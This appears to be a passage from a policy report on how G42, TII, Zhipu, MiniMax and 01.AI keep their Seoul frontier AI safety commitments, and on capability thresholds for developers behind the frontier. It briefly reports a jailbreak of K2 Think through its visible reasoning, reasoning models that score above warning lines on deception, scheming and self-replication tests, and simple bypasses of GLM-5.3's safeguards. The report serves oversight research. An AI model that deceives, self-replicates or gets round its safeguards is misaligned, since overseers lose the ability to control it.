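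The scope of the audits may also have narrowed. The framework called for audits of compliance with all of its terms, but the transparency report describes them as "external governance audits", which could mean checking that committees exist and meet without looking at how well anyone tested the models.

### Whether G42 tested its own models

In September 2025, G42 and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence launched K2 Think, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. In December 2025, Inception, a G42 company, released Jais 2 with the university and the chipmaker Cerebras. The largest version of Jais 2 has 70 billion parameters. Anyone can download the weights of both models.

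There is no known assessment of either model under G42's framework. The technical report on K2 Think gives results for refusals and jailbreak resistance, but these don't measure uplift. Soon after the launch, the security firm Adversa AI reported that it had jailbroken K2 Think by using the model's visible reasoning to learn how its safety rules worked. G42's transparency report, published four weeks after K2 Think, doesn't mention the model.

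G42 could offer the usual defence that its models trail the frontier. It could also say that they belong at Level 1, since the framework allows open release only for models without significant security risks. A line in a model card assigning the model to Level 1 would show that somebody had used the framework.

Fast Company Middle East reported that G42 put its framework into practice by introducing the X-Risks Leaderboard, an open platform that measures AI models' risks in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. The framework's own list doesn't include chemistry. In its transparency report, G42 presents two other leaderboards, one for medical models and one for Arabic, but doesn't mention X-Risks. It describes its work on testing for high-risk uses as "still developing".

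The question will matter more if G42's models improve. G42 joined an alliance for open models started by Nvidia in July 2026 (Combs, 2026, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*). Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, called frontier open models "essential". But under G42's framework, an open model must pose no significant security risk, and a strong frontier model might not meet that requirement.

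### The Technology Innovation Institute and Falcon

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) develops the Falcon models and is part of the Abu Dhabi government's Advanced Technology Research Council, according to its *Falcon Team* page. When TII signed in Seoul, its chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, called the institute a "firm believer" in trusted and secure AI, according to The National's *UAE developers join Google and Microsoft in global AI safety pledge* (2024).

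TII does not appear to have published a framework since METR's December 2025 count, though the evidence is limited. In June 2026, METR's online comparison still listed twelve frameworks, none from TII. But the page also cited version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic had replaced in February, so METR may not have updated the page for months.

TII kept releasing models in the meantime. It published the Falcon-H1 family in May 2025, in sizes from 0.5 billion to 34 billion parameters, and a small reasoning model, Falcon-H1R, in January 2026. TII trained the largest Falcon-H1 on about 18 trillion tokens. By the formula applied to Microsoft's model:

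6 × (34 × 10^9) × (18 × 10^12) ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP

This is a little over a third of the EU's threshold and almost the same as the compute TII used for Falcon 180B in 2023. TII therefore has a good argument, better than Mistral's, that its models have fallen behind the frontier. TII is not known to have made that argument publicly or to have tested a Falcon model for biological or cyber uplift.

A developer in this position needs only a short framework. METR offers a sample text called "AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI", which TII could adapt by stating what level of capability would trigger more serious testing. TII's public statements are much more general than that. As TII's chief executive, Ray O Johnson told Computer Weekly that Abu Dhabi had focused from the outset on research that is "safe, transparent and sovereign by design". According to the article, TII's work includes AI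 safety and evaluation, so TII may have done relevant tests without publishing them.

Because TII releases most of its models openly, a framework would be most useful before it trains a much larger Falcon.

### Microsoft's investment and the chip licences

The United States has more power over G42 than anyone has under the Seoul text. US politicians had worried about G42's links with Chinese companies and about advanced American chips reaching China. In April 2024, Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The companies backed the deal with a binding agreement in which they gave the US and UAE governments assurances about secure and responsible AI. The full agreement is not known to be public, so outsiders can't tell how much it requires on model safety.

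G42 also needs US export licences for the most advanced Nvidia chips. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department authorised it to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips, on condition that it met strict security and reporting requirements. The department can refuse further licences if G42 breaks the terms, which is a much heavier penalty than any it would face for ignoring its own safety framework.

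G42's answer to these conditions is what it calls the Regulated Technology Environment, a secure computing system that it developed with guidance from both governments. Middle East AI News' *G42 announces assurance framework project for Pax Silica* lists its main controls, though the newsletter discloses that it used AI to write the item:

- G42 screens staff, restricts physical and remote access to the chips, and keeps regulated systems separate from others.
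- It monitors and logs activity, with controls based on a US government cybersecurity standard.
- It plans to prove where the chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised.
- It also plans to track computing work with cryptographic methods, down to the tokens that models process.

The last two items were plans as of January 2026, when the UAE had just joined Pax Silica, a US-led effort to secure the supply of chips and AI technology. G42 would collect most of the evidence itself and share it with regulators. Cryptographic records are harder to falsify than a written declaration, but someone outside G42 still has to check that the system covers every chip.

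These controls could stop smugglers from moving chips to another country, intruders from stealing weights, and unauthorised customers from using the hardware. They don't measure whether a model can help design a pathogen, and G42 could train such a model without moving the chips or breaching any licence condition. It could then release the weights, unless unpublished terms in the licence or the agreement with Microsoft forbid it. Compliance with the chip rules is therefore good evidence about security but very weak evidence about G42's safety framework.

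### Ownership and the press

Both organisations are close to the state. TII belongs to the Abu Dhabi government. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, is a G42 shareholder. If the UAE set up an inspector for the Seoul commitments, that inspector would have to investigate a government-owned institute and a company chaired by the president's brother.

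Local journalists are not well placed to do it instead. Reporters Without Borders ranked the UAE 160th of 180 countries for press freedom in 2024. The National, which covered both TII's signing and G42's new alliance, belongs to a media company owned by Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, another of the president's brothers. That ownership doesn't make its reports false, but the paper is unlikely to report a missed audit.

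There is no known insider account from G42 or TII like the one that exposed Microsoft's Bing trials. G42 has an anonymous hotline, run by an outside company, where employees and partners can raise concerns about AI. Its transparency report doesn't give the number of concerns raised or describe how G42 responded.

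## Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI in China

According to METR's December 2025 count, China's three Seoul signatories, like TII, had not published a safety framework. But they had signed a separate safety pledge in China, which raises the question of whether that pledge can substitute for the Seoul one.

Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, signed in May 2024, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined three days before the Paris deadline. MiniMax makes multimodal models and role-playing chatbots, while 01.AI specialised in open-source language models, as MLex reported at the time.

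### 01.AI's retreat from large models

Kai-Fu Lee, a former Google and Microsoft executive, founded 01.AI. In January 2025, he said the company would stop training the largest models and concentrate on smaller ones and on business applications. A month later, it signed the Seoul commitments, which concern frontier models.

This gives 01.AI a better excuse than Zhipu or MiniMax, because a promise to halt a dangerous model has little effect on a company that isn't training one. But 01.AI could still have published a page on what it would do if it resumed training and how it checks any models from other developers that it builds into its products.

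### Conflicting records on Zhipu's framework

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a brief list of where eight AI developers stood on the Seoul commitments. The institute wrote that Zhipu had published a safety framework and was still putting it into practice. A month later, the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) reported "No safety framework publicly found" for Zhipu.

The first entry probably came from Zhipu itself. The Future of Life Institute surveys developers, and its *Survey Responses* (2025) includes the question it asked about frameworks. One possible answer was "Published & Implementation in progress", which is almost exactly the wording of Zhipu's entry. Another was that the company had not yet published an official framework, so it seems that Zhipu could have admitted it had no framework and instead claimed to have one.

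This may have been an honest misunderstanding. The survey question covered both Seoul signatories and companies trying to implement "equivalent safety frameworks", and Zhipu may have counted its Chinese pledge or an internal policy. But the Future of Life Institute surveyed companies again in 2026 and invited them to link to their public policies. Zhipu replied, and the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June, still found no published framework, almost sixteen months after one was due.

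### What outsiders know about the GLM models

GLM-5, Zhipu's flagship in that index, has very little published testing for severe risks. According to the institute's evidence table, Zhipu released the same version of the model that went through its final round of safety evaluations, which suggests that it did run some. But the table gives no details of any biological or chemical tests, so outsiders can't tell what Zhipu tested for or what result would have delayed the release.

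Zhipu's technical report includes a cyber result for GLM-5, which scored 43.2% on CyberGym. The test has 1,507 tasks based on flaws in real open-source software, so GLM-5 would have solved about 650 of them. Microsoft's MDASH system later scored 95.95% on the same test. The Future of Life Institute did not count Zhipu's result as risk assessment, because Zhipu presented it as a measure of ability and didn't connect it to a level of danger. Mistral presented its Cybench score in much the same way.

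There is more outside evidence on the previous model, GLM-4.6. The institute's 2025 index included results from the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit that runs a public leaderboard. Lower scores appear to be better on all six tests:

| Test | What a high score appears to mean | GLM-4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Red Teaming | Attackers often succeed when the model acts as an agent | 83.4 | 40.0 | 54.0 | 90.6 |
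| Virology refusal | The model rarely refuses hazardous virology questions | 100.0 | 31.5 | 92.5 | 100.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, miscalibration | The model is much more confident than it should be | 80.0 | 64.1 | 50.0 | 72.0 |
| MASK | The model often lies under pressure | 42.7 | 3.9 | 20.7 | 44.3 |
| Machiavelli | The model behaves unethically in text-based games | 67.1 | 73.7 | 76.6 | 83.9 |
| TextQuests Harm | The model does wanton harm in text adventures | 18.7 | 19.6 | 17.2 | 15.9 |
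| Average | | 65.3 | 38.8 | 51.8 | 67.8 |

GLM-4.6 came sixth of the eight models, slightly ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. These scores don't show that Zhipu is unusually careless. GLM-4.6 seems to have refused nothing on the virology test, and Gemini also refused nothing. But Google keeps Gemini's weights private, while Zhipu released those of GLM-4.6 without tamper-resistant safeguards, according to the Future of Life Institute.

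None of the six tests measures uplift. The virology result shows only whether the model answers, and its answers may be wrong. Amazon used the same questions to measure accuracy, and a comparable score for GLM-5 would be better evidence of the danger than the refusal rate.

The institute gave Zhipu a D- overall in 2026, but its reviewers credited the company with some safety research built into its products and some preparation for incidents. They found no clear whistleblowing channel, so the public would be less likely to learn of a skipped test. The institute's index covers nine companies but not MiniMax or 01.AI, so neither has had this scrutiny.

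### The Chinese industry pledge

Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments of December 2024. China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance organised the commitments. The Alliance is part of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute. The seventeen initial signatories included Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. DeepSeek and Alibaba also signed, although neither has signed the Seoul commitments.

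AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) has an English text with six promises. The companies undertook to set up safety teams, test models, protect data, secure their infrastructure, be open about their models, and research the risks of new uses of AI. Some of this overlaps with the Seoul text, but the parts that matter most for severe risks are missing or much weaker:

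| Subject | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Frontier models | AI models in general |
| Testing | Before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training | Red teaming before a release or update |
| Main focus of tests | Severe risks | Reasoning and decision-making, and uses such as education, health care, finance and law |
| Limit on danger | Thresholds for intolerable risk | "Realistic safety risk baselines" that the company defines |
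| If safeguards fall short | Do not develop or deploy the model | No equivalent |
| Publication | A safety framework by February 2025 | Information on safety governance and on a model's abilities, limits and risks, with no deadline |

The Chinese text is stricter in two ways. Companies promised to test every model before release, without the qualifier "as appropriate", and the promise covers models that trail the frontier. They also agreed to take suitable safety measures when they open-source a model, which is relevant to Zhipu. But a company could keep all six promises without testing for biological weapons risks or naming a danger that would stop a release.

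Observers have disagreed about how much the two pledges have in common. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, noted strong similarities in language and thought they could lead to more Chinese participation at the Paris summit. MiniMax and 01.AI did join the Seoul commitments within weeks. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) used the Chinese pledge as an example of "imagined convergence" with Western ideas. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a promise about it may mainly concern data protection or hackers. Two of the six promises are about those subjects, which supports the more cautious reading.

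### The 2025 version and the follow-up

CAICT and its partners presented a revised text at a conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. Secrss (2025), a Chinese security news site, reprinted it in both languages. The revised text adds a seventh promise, on international cooperation, and the sixth now covers the misuse of AI in "frontier fields" and high-risk situations. It still contains no thresholds and no promise to halt.

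In the 2024 version, however, companies promised to research "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots. The new text omits that phrase, which was the closest the pledge came to mentioning loss of control. Naver also dropped loss of control when it revised its framework in 2026.

CAICT announced that it would follow up with the signatories through disclosures and testing, and wrote that foreign experts at the conference had praised the companies' progress. Several large signatories reportedly disclosed that month how they had carried out the first version of the pledge. It isn't clear whether Zhipu, MiniMax or 01.AI were among them, or whether the disclosures covered severe risks. CAICT's president, who leads the follow-up, is also secretary-general of the Alliance, the industry group that organised the pledge.

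CAICT released the new text through the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of research institutions founded in February 2025. According to *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a commentary AI Frontiers published later that year, the association had no dedicated staff or budget and worked mainly on international engagement. It therefore lacked the means to inspect companies.

### What Chinese rules require

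Chinese companies have legal duties as well as voluntary commitments. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public in China a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion have had to carry out a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. The service must not produce content such as calls to overthrow the state, pornography or discrimination. The regulator can therefore keep a chatbot off the market, a power that no government has under the Seoul commitments.

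But these rules cover public services in China, not models that a company only develops or uses internally. The regulator publishes the names of registered services but not their assessments, so outsiders can tell that a company passed a review but not whether anyone checked if its model would help with weapons.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) describes several other layers of Chinese AI governance, including national guidance, ethics rules for science, voluntary standards and local measures. Few of them oblige these companies to deal with severe risks:

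- A voluntary national standard on security for generative AI covers training data, the model and safety assessments, but not frontier risks, according to the Future of Life Institute.
- Another voluntary standard, on risk management, does list CBRN misuse and loss of control among the sources of risk that companies should consider.
- Shanghai and Shenzhen have binding local rules on assessing high-risk systems, but the Future of Life Institute found that they did not directly apply to Zhipu.

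A Chinese safety standard for generative AI, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, includes MiniMax and 01.AI in a long list of organisations. They presumably helped to draft it, which would give them some knowledge of safety testing but wouldn't show that they had done any.

Labelling AI-made content is the clearest example of a Seoul commitment that Chinese rules also require. A binding Chinese standard requires labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and specifies details such as the size of a label or how fast a voice should read it. The Future of Life Institute credited Zhipu with watermarking because of this legal requirement, and didn't report a test of Zhipu's products.

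Chinese authorities also check these firms for breaches, at least on privacy. In 2025, China's National Cyber Security Information Center publicly reported that Zhipu's chatbot, Qingyan, had collected more information than its users had authorised. The authorities are not known to have published a similar finding on weapons or loss of control.

### A Chinese framework that the signatories could use

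In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It comes much closer than the industry pledge to what the Seoul text calls for. Evaluators consider where a model will be deployed, who might cause harm, and which of the model's abilities would make that harm possible. They then set a red line, which marks an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line, which marks a realistic scenario that could lead to that outcome.

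A model below the yellow line can go into ordinary use with monitoring. A model between the yellow and red lines needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model crosses a red line, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk enough. A company that adopted this method and published its own limits could meet most of the promises on thresholds and halting.

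Shanghai AI Lab also applied the method. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested 18 models from seven developers. For cyber risk, it used capture-the-flag challenges and tasks in which a model had to analyse a vulnerability and then produce a working exploit. For biology, models had to find errors in laboratory procedures and answer questions about hazardous knowledge. A self-replication test measured whether an AI agent could install a working copy of itself on another machine without human help.

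| Risk | Result |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | All models below the yellow line |
| Uncontrolled AI research | All models below the yellow line |
| Deception and scheming | Most below the yellow line, some reasoning models above it |
| Self-replication | Most below the yellow line, some reasoning models above it |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most above the yellow line |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Could not rule out that most were above the yellow line |
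| Collusion between AI agents | Tested but not assigned a zone |

No model crossed a red line, but newer models tended to have worse safety scores on cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion. The researchers said they needed more detailed threat modelling before they could draw a firmer conclusion about biological and chemical risks.

The 18 models came from American companies, Mistral and other Chinese companies, but none came from Zhipu, MiniMax or 01.AI, the three Chinese companies that had signed in Seoul. The researchers wanted a range of sizes and types and stopped adding models on 10 July 2025, so there is no reason to think that the three companies refused to take part. But the results can't show whether those companies' models were safe, and they are too old to be much use in judging GLM-5.

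AI Frontiers described the framework as a significant step forward for Chinese risk evaluation and noted that the laboratory had used testing software from the UK's AI Security Institute. It didn't mention any developer that had adopted the method. That is unfortunate, because the framework gives Chinese companies a local model that Zhipu could adapt without relying on an American or European document.

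### Whether the Chinese pledge can replace the Seoul promise

AI Frontiers concluded that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments. This seems right for Zhipu on the promise to publish a framework, though Mistral, Inflection and TII, all based outside China, missed the same deadline. The case is weaker against MiniMax and 01.AI, which signed later, especially against 01.AI.

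The companies could argue that they answer to Chinese regulators and have carried out their duties at home, which is a partial defence on labelling and perhaps on ordinary safety testing. It doesn't work for thresholds or halting, because the domestic pledge contains neither. The timing also weakens it, since MiniMax and 01.AI had already signed the Chinese pledge when they joined the Seoul commitments and so had reason to know that these went further than the Chinese pledge.

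The Future of Life Institute made this point more harshly about Zhipu in its 2026 index, which called leaving existential safety entirely to government guidance "complete passivity". This is fair criticism of a company that expects its models to become very powerful, but a little one-sided as a judgement on compliance. A Chinese company may have less freedom than an American one to announce its own limits on a technology that its government considers strategic. Even so, Zhipu chose to sign, and G42 published a framework despite its close ties to the state.

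Foreign observers may also have missed a document. METR's index is in English, and a Chinese company might have put its framework in a disclosure to CAICT or on a Chinese-language website. Zhipu and MiniMax are also listed in Hong Kong and may have described their safety controls to investors. This is hard to rule out for MiniMax and 01.AI, because few outsiders seem to have looked closely at them.

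It is much less likely for Zhipu. The institute asked the company directly in two surveys, and the institute's review panel includes Yi Zeng, the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, who would probably recognise a Chinese framework. If Zhipu had a particular document in mind when it claimed to have published a framework, it could settle the matter by linking to it.

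## Whether capability thresholds bind developers behind the frontier

Zhipu has never named a level of danger at which it would hold back a model. A company whose models trail the leaders could reply that naming one would have changed nothing, because its models would have stayed below it. If that is true, no breaches have been reported because no model reached the point where the promises would apply.

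### How a company can keep an if-then promise by doing nothing

In the Seoul text, a company promises not to develop or deploy a model if its risk passes the threshold and safeguards can't bring it back down. Because the promise is conditional, a company whose models never meet that condition keeps it whatever else the company does.

Amazon is the clearest case. In its published tests, Nova Premier and Nova 2 Lite fell below all three of its thresholds, so it did not have to take further action on either model. That counts as compliance, but outsiders can learn little from it about what Amazon would do with a model that crossed a threshold.

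Most signatories can't use this defence in the same way. METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the twelve frameworks it compared in December 2025, and the other eight signatories had no framework for severe risks. Eleven of the twenty companies, including Cohere, Naver, Mistral and Zhipu, therefore had no threshold for their models to stay below. The Seoul commitments include setting thresholds in advance, so having harmless models doesn't excuse a company from setting them.

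The duties in the text depend on different things:

| Duty | What brings it into force | What a company with weaker models owes |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | A date | The document |
| Set thresholds and explain them | The same date | The thresholds |
| Assess models for severe risks | A plan to deploy a model | An assessment, which can be cheap |
| Report on capabilities and limits | Having models to report on | The report |
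| Keep risk below the threshold | A model that comes close to it | Nothing yet |
| Halt development or deployment | A model above it, with safeguards that fall short | Nothing yet |

A company could still argue that it owes none of these because the commitments cover only frontier models, but that argument about scope also needs evidence about the company's models.

The duty to assess matters most here, because a company only knows that a model is below a threshold if somebody has measured it. The measurement doesn't have to be expensive. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a sample framework for developers behind the frontier, lets a company argue that its model very likely lacks a dangerous ability if another developer's generally stronger model lacked it in published tests.

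### Three ways to decide which models count

A rule can cover models that reach a fixed level of ability, models that used a certain amount of training compute, or models close to the best of their time. These rules give similar answers for the leading developers and very different ones for a follower:

| Rule | Example | As the frontier moves | As training gets cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ability | Amazon's thresholds | No effect, so an improving follower eventually reaches the line | The follower reaches the line sooner |
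| Training compute | The EU, California and New York laws | No effect | A follower can become more capable without reaching the line |
| Position relative to the best models | The Seoul definition of a frontier model | The line rises, and a follower that keeps its distance never reaches it | It depends on whether followers gain more than leaders |

A fixed capability threshold and one set relative to the frontier can cover different models, as Mistral's Medium series illustrates. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmark results into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which GPT-5 scores 150. Mistral Medium 3 scored 135.3 in May 2025, about 12 points below the best model of the time. Medium 3.5 scored 142.5 in April 2026, but the gap had grown to 19 points. A rule covering every model above 140 would apply only to Medium 3.5, while a rule covering every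 model within 15 points of the leader would apply only to Medium 3.

The relative rule has a serious flaw if the aim is to prevent harm, because a model doesn't become less able to help someone build a weapon when a competitor releases a better one. The rule makes more sense if the aim is to put the burden of testing on the companies most likely to encounter new dangers first.

Compute rules have a different problem, which is that they can cover a weaker model and miss a stronger one. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4 in 2023, and that Zhipu used about a fifth as much, 4.4 × 10^24, to train GLM-4.7 in 2025. GLM-4.7 scored almost 19 points higher, but on these figures the EU's threshold of 10^25 would cover only GPT-4. The estimates are uncertain, but they would have to be wrong by more than a factor of two to put GLM-4.7 over the threshold. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1,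 which probably also fell just short of 10^25, fits the same pattern.

Still, a compute threshold is the easiest of the three to apply before anyone has tested the model. A threshold defined by a fixed ability requires good tests, and a company that doesn't want to reach it can choose poor ones.

### How far behind the followers are

Most measurements of the gap compare the best open-weight models with the best closed ones. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models had trailed by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on the ECI. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) then published cyber test results for particular open-weight models in July, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested one of those models, in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*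 (2026). In October, Epoch AI added an estimate for cyber ability to its *Open-weight models* page.

| Source | Ability | Open model | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | General | Best open models since January | Average over several | 4 months |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
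| AISI | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI | Attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI | Attacks on simulated networks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | None; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | The frontier of the time | 6–7 months |

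AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks testing skills such as finding vulnerabilities and breaking cryptography. One of its simulated networks required 32 successive steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimated would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI puts the gap at 4 to 7 months, narrower than the 6 to 10 months it had measured through most of 2025. Even seven months seems to understate DeepSeek's lag slightly, because V4-Pro did worse on the networks than a model that was seven months older and hadn't been at the cyber frontier even when it was new. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. It also can't tell from them whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

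These numbers may understate the gap in general ability. Epoch AI warns that developers of open-weight models seem to tune them to well-known benchmarks more aggressively than developers of closed models do. CAISI's results fit that pattern. GLM-5.2 slightly outscored Claude Opus 4.8 on a public test of graduate-level science but scored 42% to Opus's 61% on a private software test that CAISI wrote.

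Of the companies that signed in Seoul, these lags describe Zhipu and hardly anyone else. DeepSeek didn't sign, and Moonshot, whose Kimi models are among the other leading open ones, didn't either. The ECI scores of the other signatories' models are more useful for judging their excuses. The last two columns below give the earliest frontier model that scored at least as well and the time between the two releases:

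| Model | Release | ECI | First frontier model at or above it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 152.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 7 months |
| MiniMax-M3 | June 2026 | 147.8 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 10 months |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | April 2026 | 142.5 | o1, December 2024 | 16 months |
| Microsoft Phi-4 | December 2024 | 131.0 | o1-mini, September 2024 | 3 months |
| Amazon Nova Pro | December 2024 | 123.9 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 21 months |

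The uncertainty is large. Epoch AI gives MiniMax-M3 a range of 143 to 151, so it could be as little as six to seven months behind the frontier or more than a year behind. The Microsoft and Amazon models are also old. Phi-4 is a small research model and is weak evidence of what Microsoft AI builds now, and Amazon has replaced Nova Pro.

The list has no score for any Cohere or Naver model released up to the end of July 2026. Epoch scores a model only if it has at least four benchmark results for it, so there may have been too few for theirs. Both companies' best defence is that their models trail the frontier, but they can't use the index to show by how much.

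Other rankings can't easily replace the missing comparison. Artificial Analysis keeps revising its index, and scores from different versions aren't comparable. Cohere reported 37 for Command A+ in May 2026. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 53 on the later version 4.3. Mistral Large 4 scored 26.0 on version 5.0, according to an October snapshot kept by the researcher Sebastian Raschka. The difference between Cohere's score and Mistral's is therefore not evidence that Cohere was far ahead. The only newer Amazon figure that allows a fair comparison is an estimate of 14 for a preview of Nova 2 Pro, on an Artificial Analysis page that lists Mistral Small 4 at 11.

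### A worked example from February 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and, as a precaution, treated its cybersecurity capability as High, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before the company deploys a model at that level. A developer 4 to 7 months behind should have a comparable model between early June and early September 2026.

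This calculation makes several assumptions:

- The follower is about as good as the best open-weight developers. A company that trails by 16 months, like Mistral on the ECI, would get there in June 2027.
- The lag that AISI measured with older models also holds for this one.
- Similar scores on cyber tests mean a similar ability to cause harm.
- The follower draws its line where OpenAI does. Amazon's or Microsoft's wording could give a different answer for the same model.
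- OpenAI was right to treat the model as High. It acted as a precaution, so a model with equal scores might still be below the line.

The prediction held up well. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, a little over four months after GPT-5.3-Codex, and AISI found the two comparable on its short tasks at all four levels of difficulty. CAISI matched GLM-5.2's cyber ability to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out on the same day as GPT-5.3-Codex. GLM-5.2 did less well on the networks, where it got only about as far as a model from November 2025.

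If Zhipu had adopted OpenAI's threshold, it would have had good reason to treat GLM-5.2 as High in June. It would then have needed strong safeguards before release, which are hard to provide for a model that anyone can download and retrain. Zhipu published the weights without breaking any threshold, because it hadn't set one. At least for Zhipu, the explanation that its models were too weak for its promises to apply no longer held as of the summer of 2026.

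When Zhipu presented its next model, GLM-5.3, on 14 August, it held back the weights. It explained that the model had become better at finding vulnerabilities than planned and that it wanted to strengthen the safeguards first (Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*). It released the weights on 28 August. In Zhipu's own tests, the score on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in building an attack from a known flaw, had risen from 24.4 to 54.4. The two-week delay is close to what a safety framework would have required, and Zhipu deserves some credit for it. But because Zhipu published neither a threshold nor a standard for the safeguards, outsiders can't tell what level of protection it was aiming for or whether it reached it. Anthropic, a competitor, later reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in most of its tests (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in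 *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*).

The example doesn't fully apply to Mistral. The general index puts Mistral's arrival in 2027, but Mistral Large 4 solved 93% of the Cybench hacking challenges in October 2026. With specialised training, a model can reach a cyber threshold long before its general score would suggest, which is a good reason to test for the dangerous ability itself.

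### Whether a follower adds any risk

A developer behind the frontier can also argue that its model makes no difference even if it reaches a threshold, because stronger models already exist and anyone who wants help with an attack will use one of those.

This argument assumes that attackers can get the stronger model to help them, and often they can't. Closed developers can monitor accounts, filter answers and ban users, and they have restricted access to some of their best cyber models. The follower's model should be compared with the best help an attacker can actually get, and a weaker model can easily provide more than that if it has no filters.

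CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 show the difference. On ExploitBench, the model captured 21% of the available points, against 38% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 41% for GPT-5.5. But CAISI ran the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, and the public can't use those versions. When CAISI tested safeguards, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions but never refused to continue on ten exploit-building tasks. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models. CAISI measured only willingness and detail on those questions, so the answers may have been wrong. The results are also a lower limit on how willing GLM-5.2 is to help, because someone who runs the model privately can remove its refusals.

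A follower's model can also add risk by being cheaper to use. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $6.12 for GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, against $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 for each of six releases. These savings might matter to a small criminal group, though not to a well-funded intelligence agency.

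The argument is much better for an open model that arrives after stronger open ones. When Mistral released Medium 3.5 on 28 April 2026, anyone could already download GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, which scored more than 8 points higher on the ECI, so holding back Medium 3.5 would have done little to stop an attacker. The argument is weaker for GLM-5.2, which AISI found to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model at the time of testing. The marginal risk therefore depends on whether a model is the first of its strength that people can use freely, and a company well behind the frontier can still release such a model. A fair estimate of that risk would also subtract the benefits to defenders.

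Some frameworks use a version of the marginal-risk argument, and their choice of baseline largely determines what they would require of a developer behind the frontier. In the passages METR collected, OpenAI measures the help a model gives a novice with biological or chemical weapons against the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's first CBRN level uses a baseline without generative AI. Neither baseline changes when a competitor releases a stronger model, so a follower using either would face the same test as the leader did. Meta's thresholds depend instead on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat. A follower that copied this wording might never reach its threshold, since a stronger model would usually enable the same threat. Microsoft's framework allows a comparison with existing tools, including open-weight models, which could also make a threshold harder for a follower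 to reach.

A moving baseline is defensible for one release, but small increases in risk add up over many. If ten developers each compare their model with the other nine, each can conclude that its own adds almost nothing, while the help available to an attacker keeps growing. A company could avoid this by comparing its model with what was available on a fixed date, as OpenAI does, and then explaining separately why it thinks releasing the model adds little risk.

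### METR's sample framework for developers behind the frontier

METR's sample text gives followers a way to make a real promise without the costs of a leading laboratory. A developer starts with "pre-frontier measures" and may consider its models safe, as far as catastrophic risk is concerned, while three things are true:

1. They score below a set of general benchmarks, fixed by way of example just under the best models of early 2024.
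2. They score well below those models and human experts on cheap tests related to weapons, hacking and AI research.
3. The developer hasn't specially trained them on chemical or biological data.

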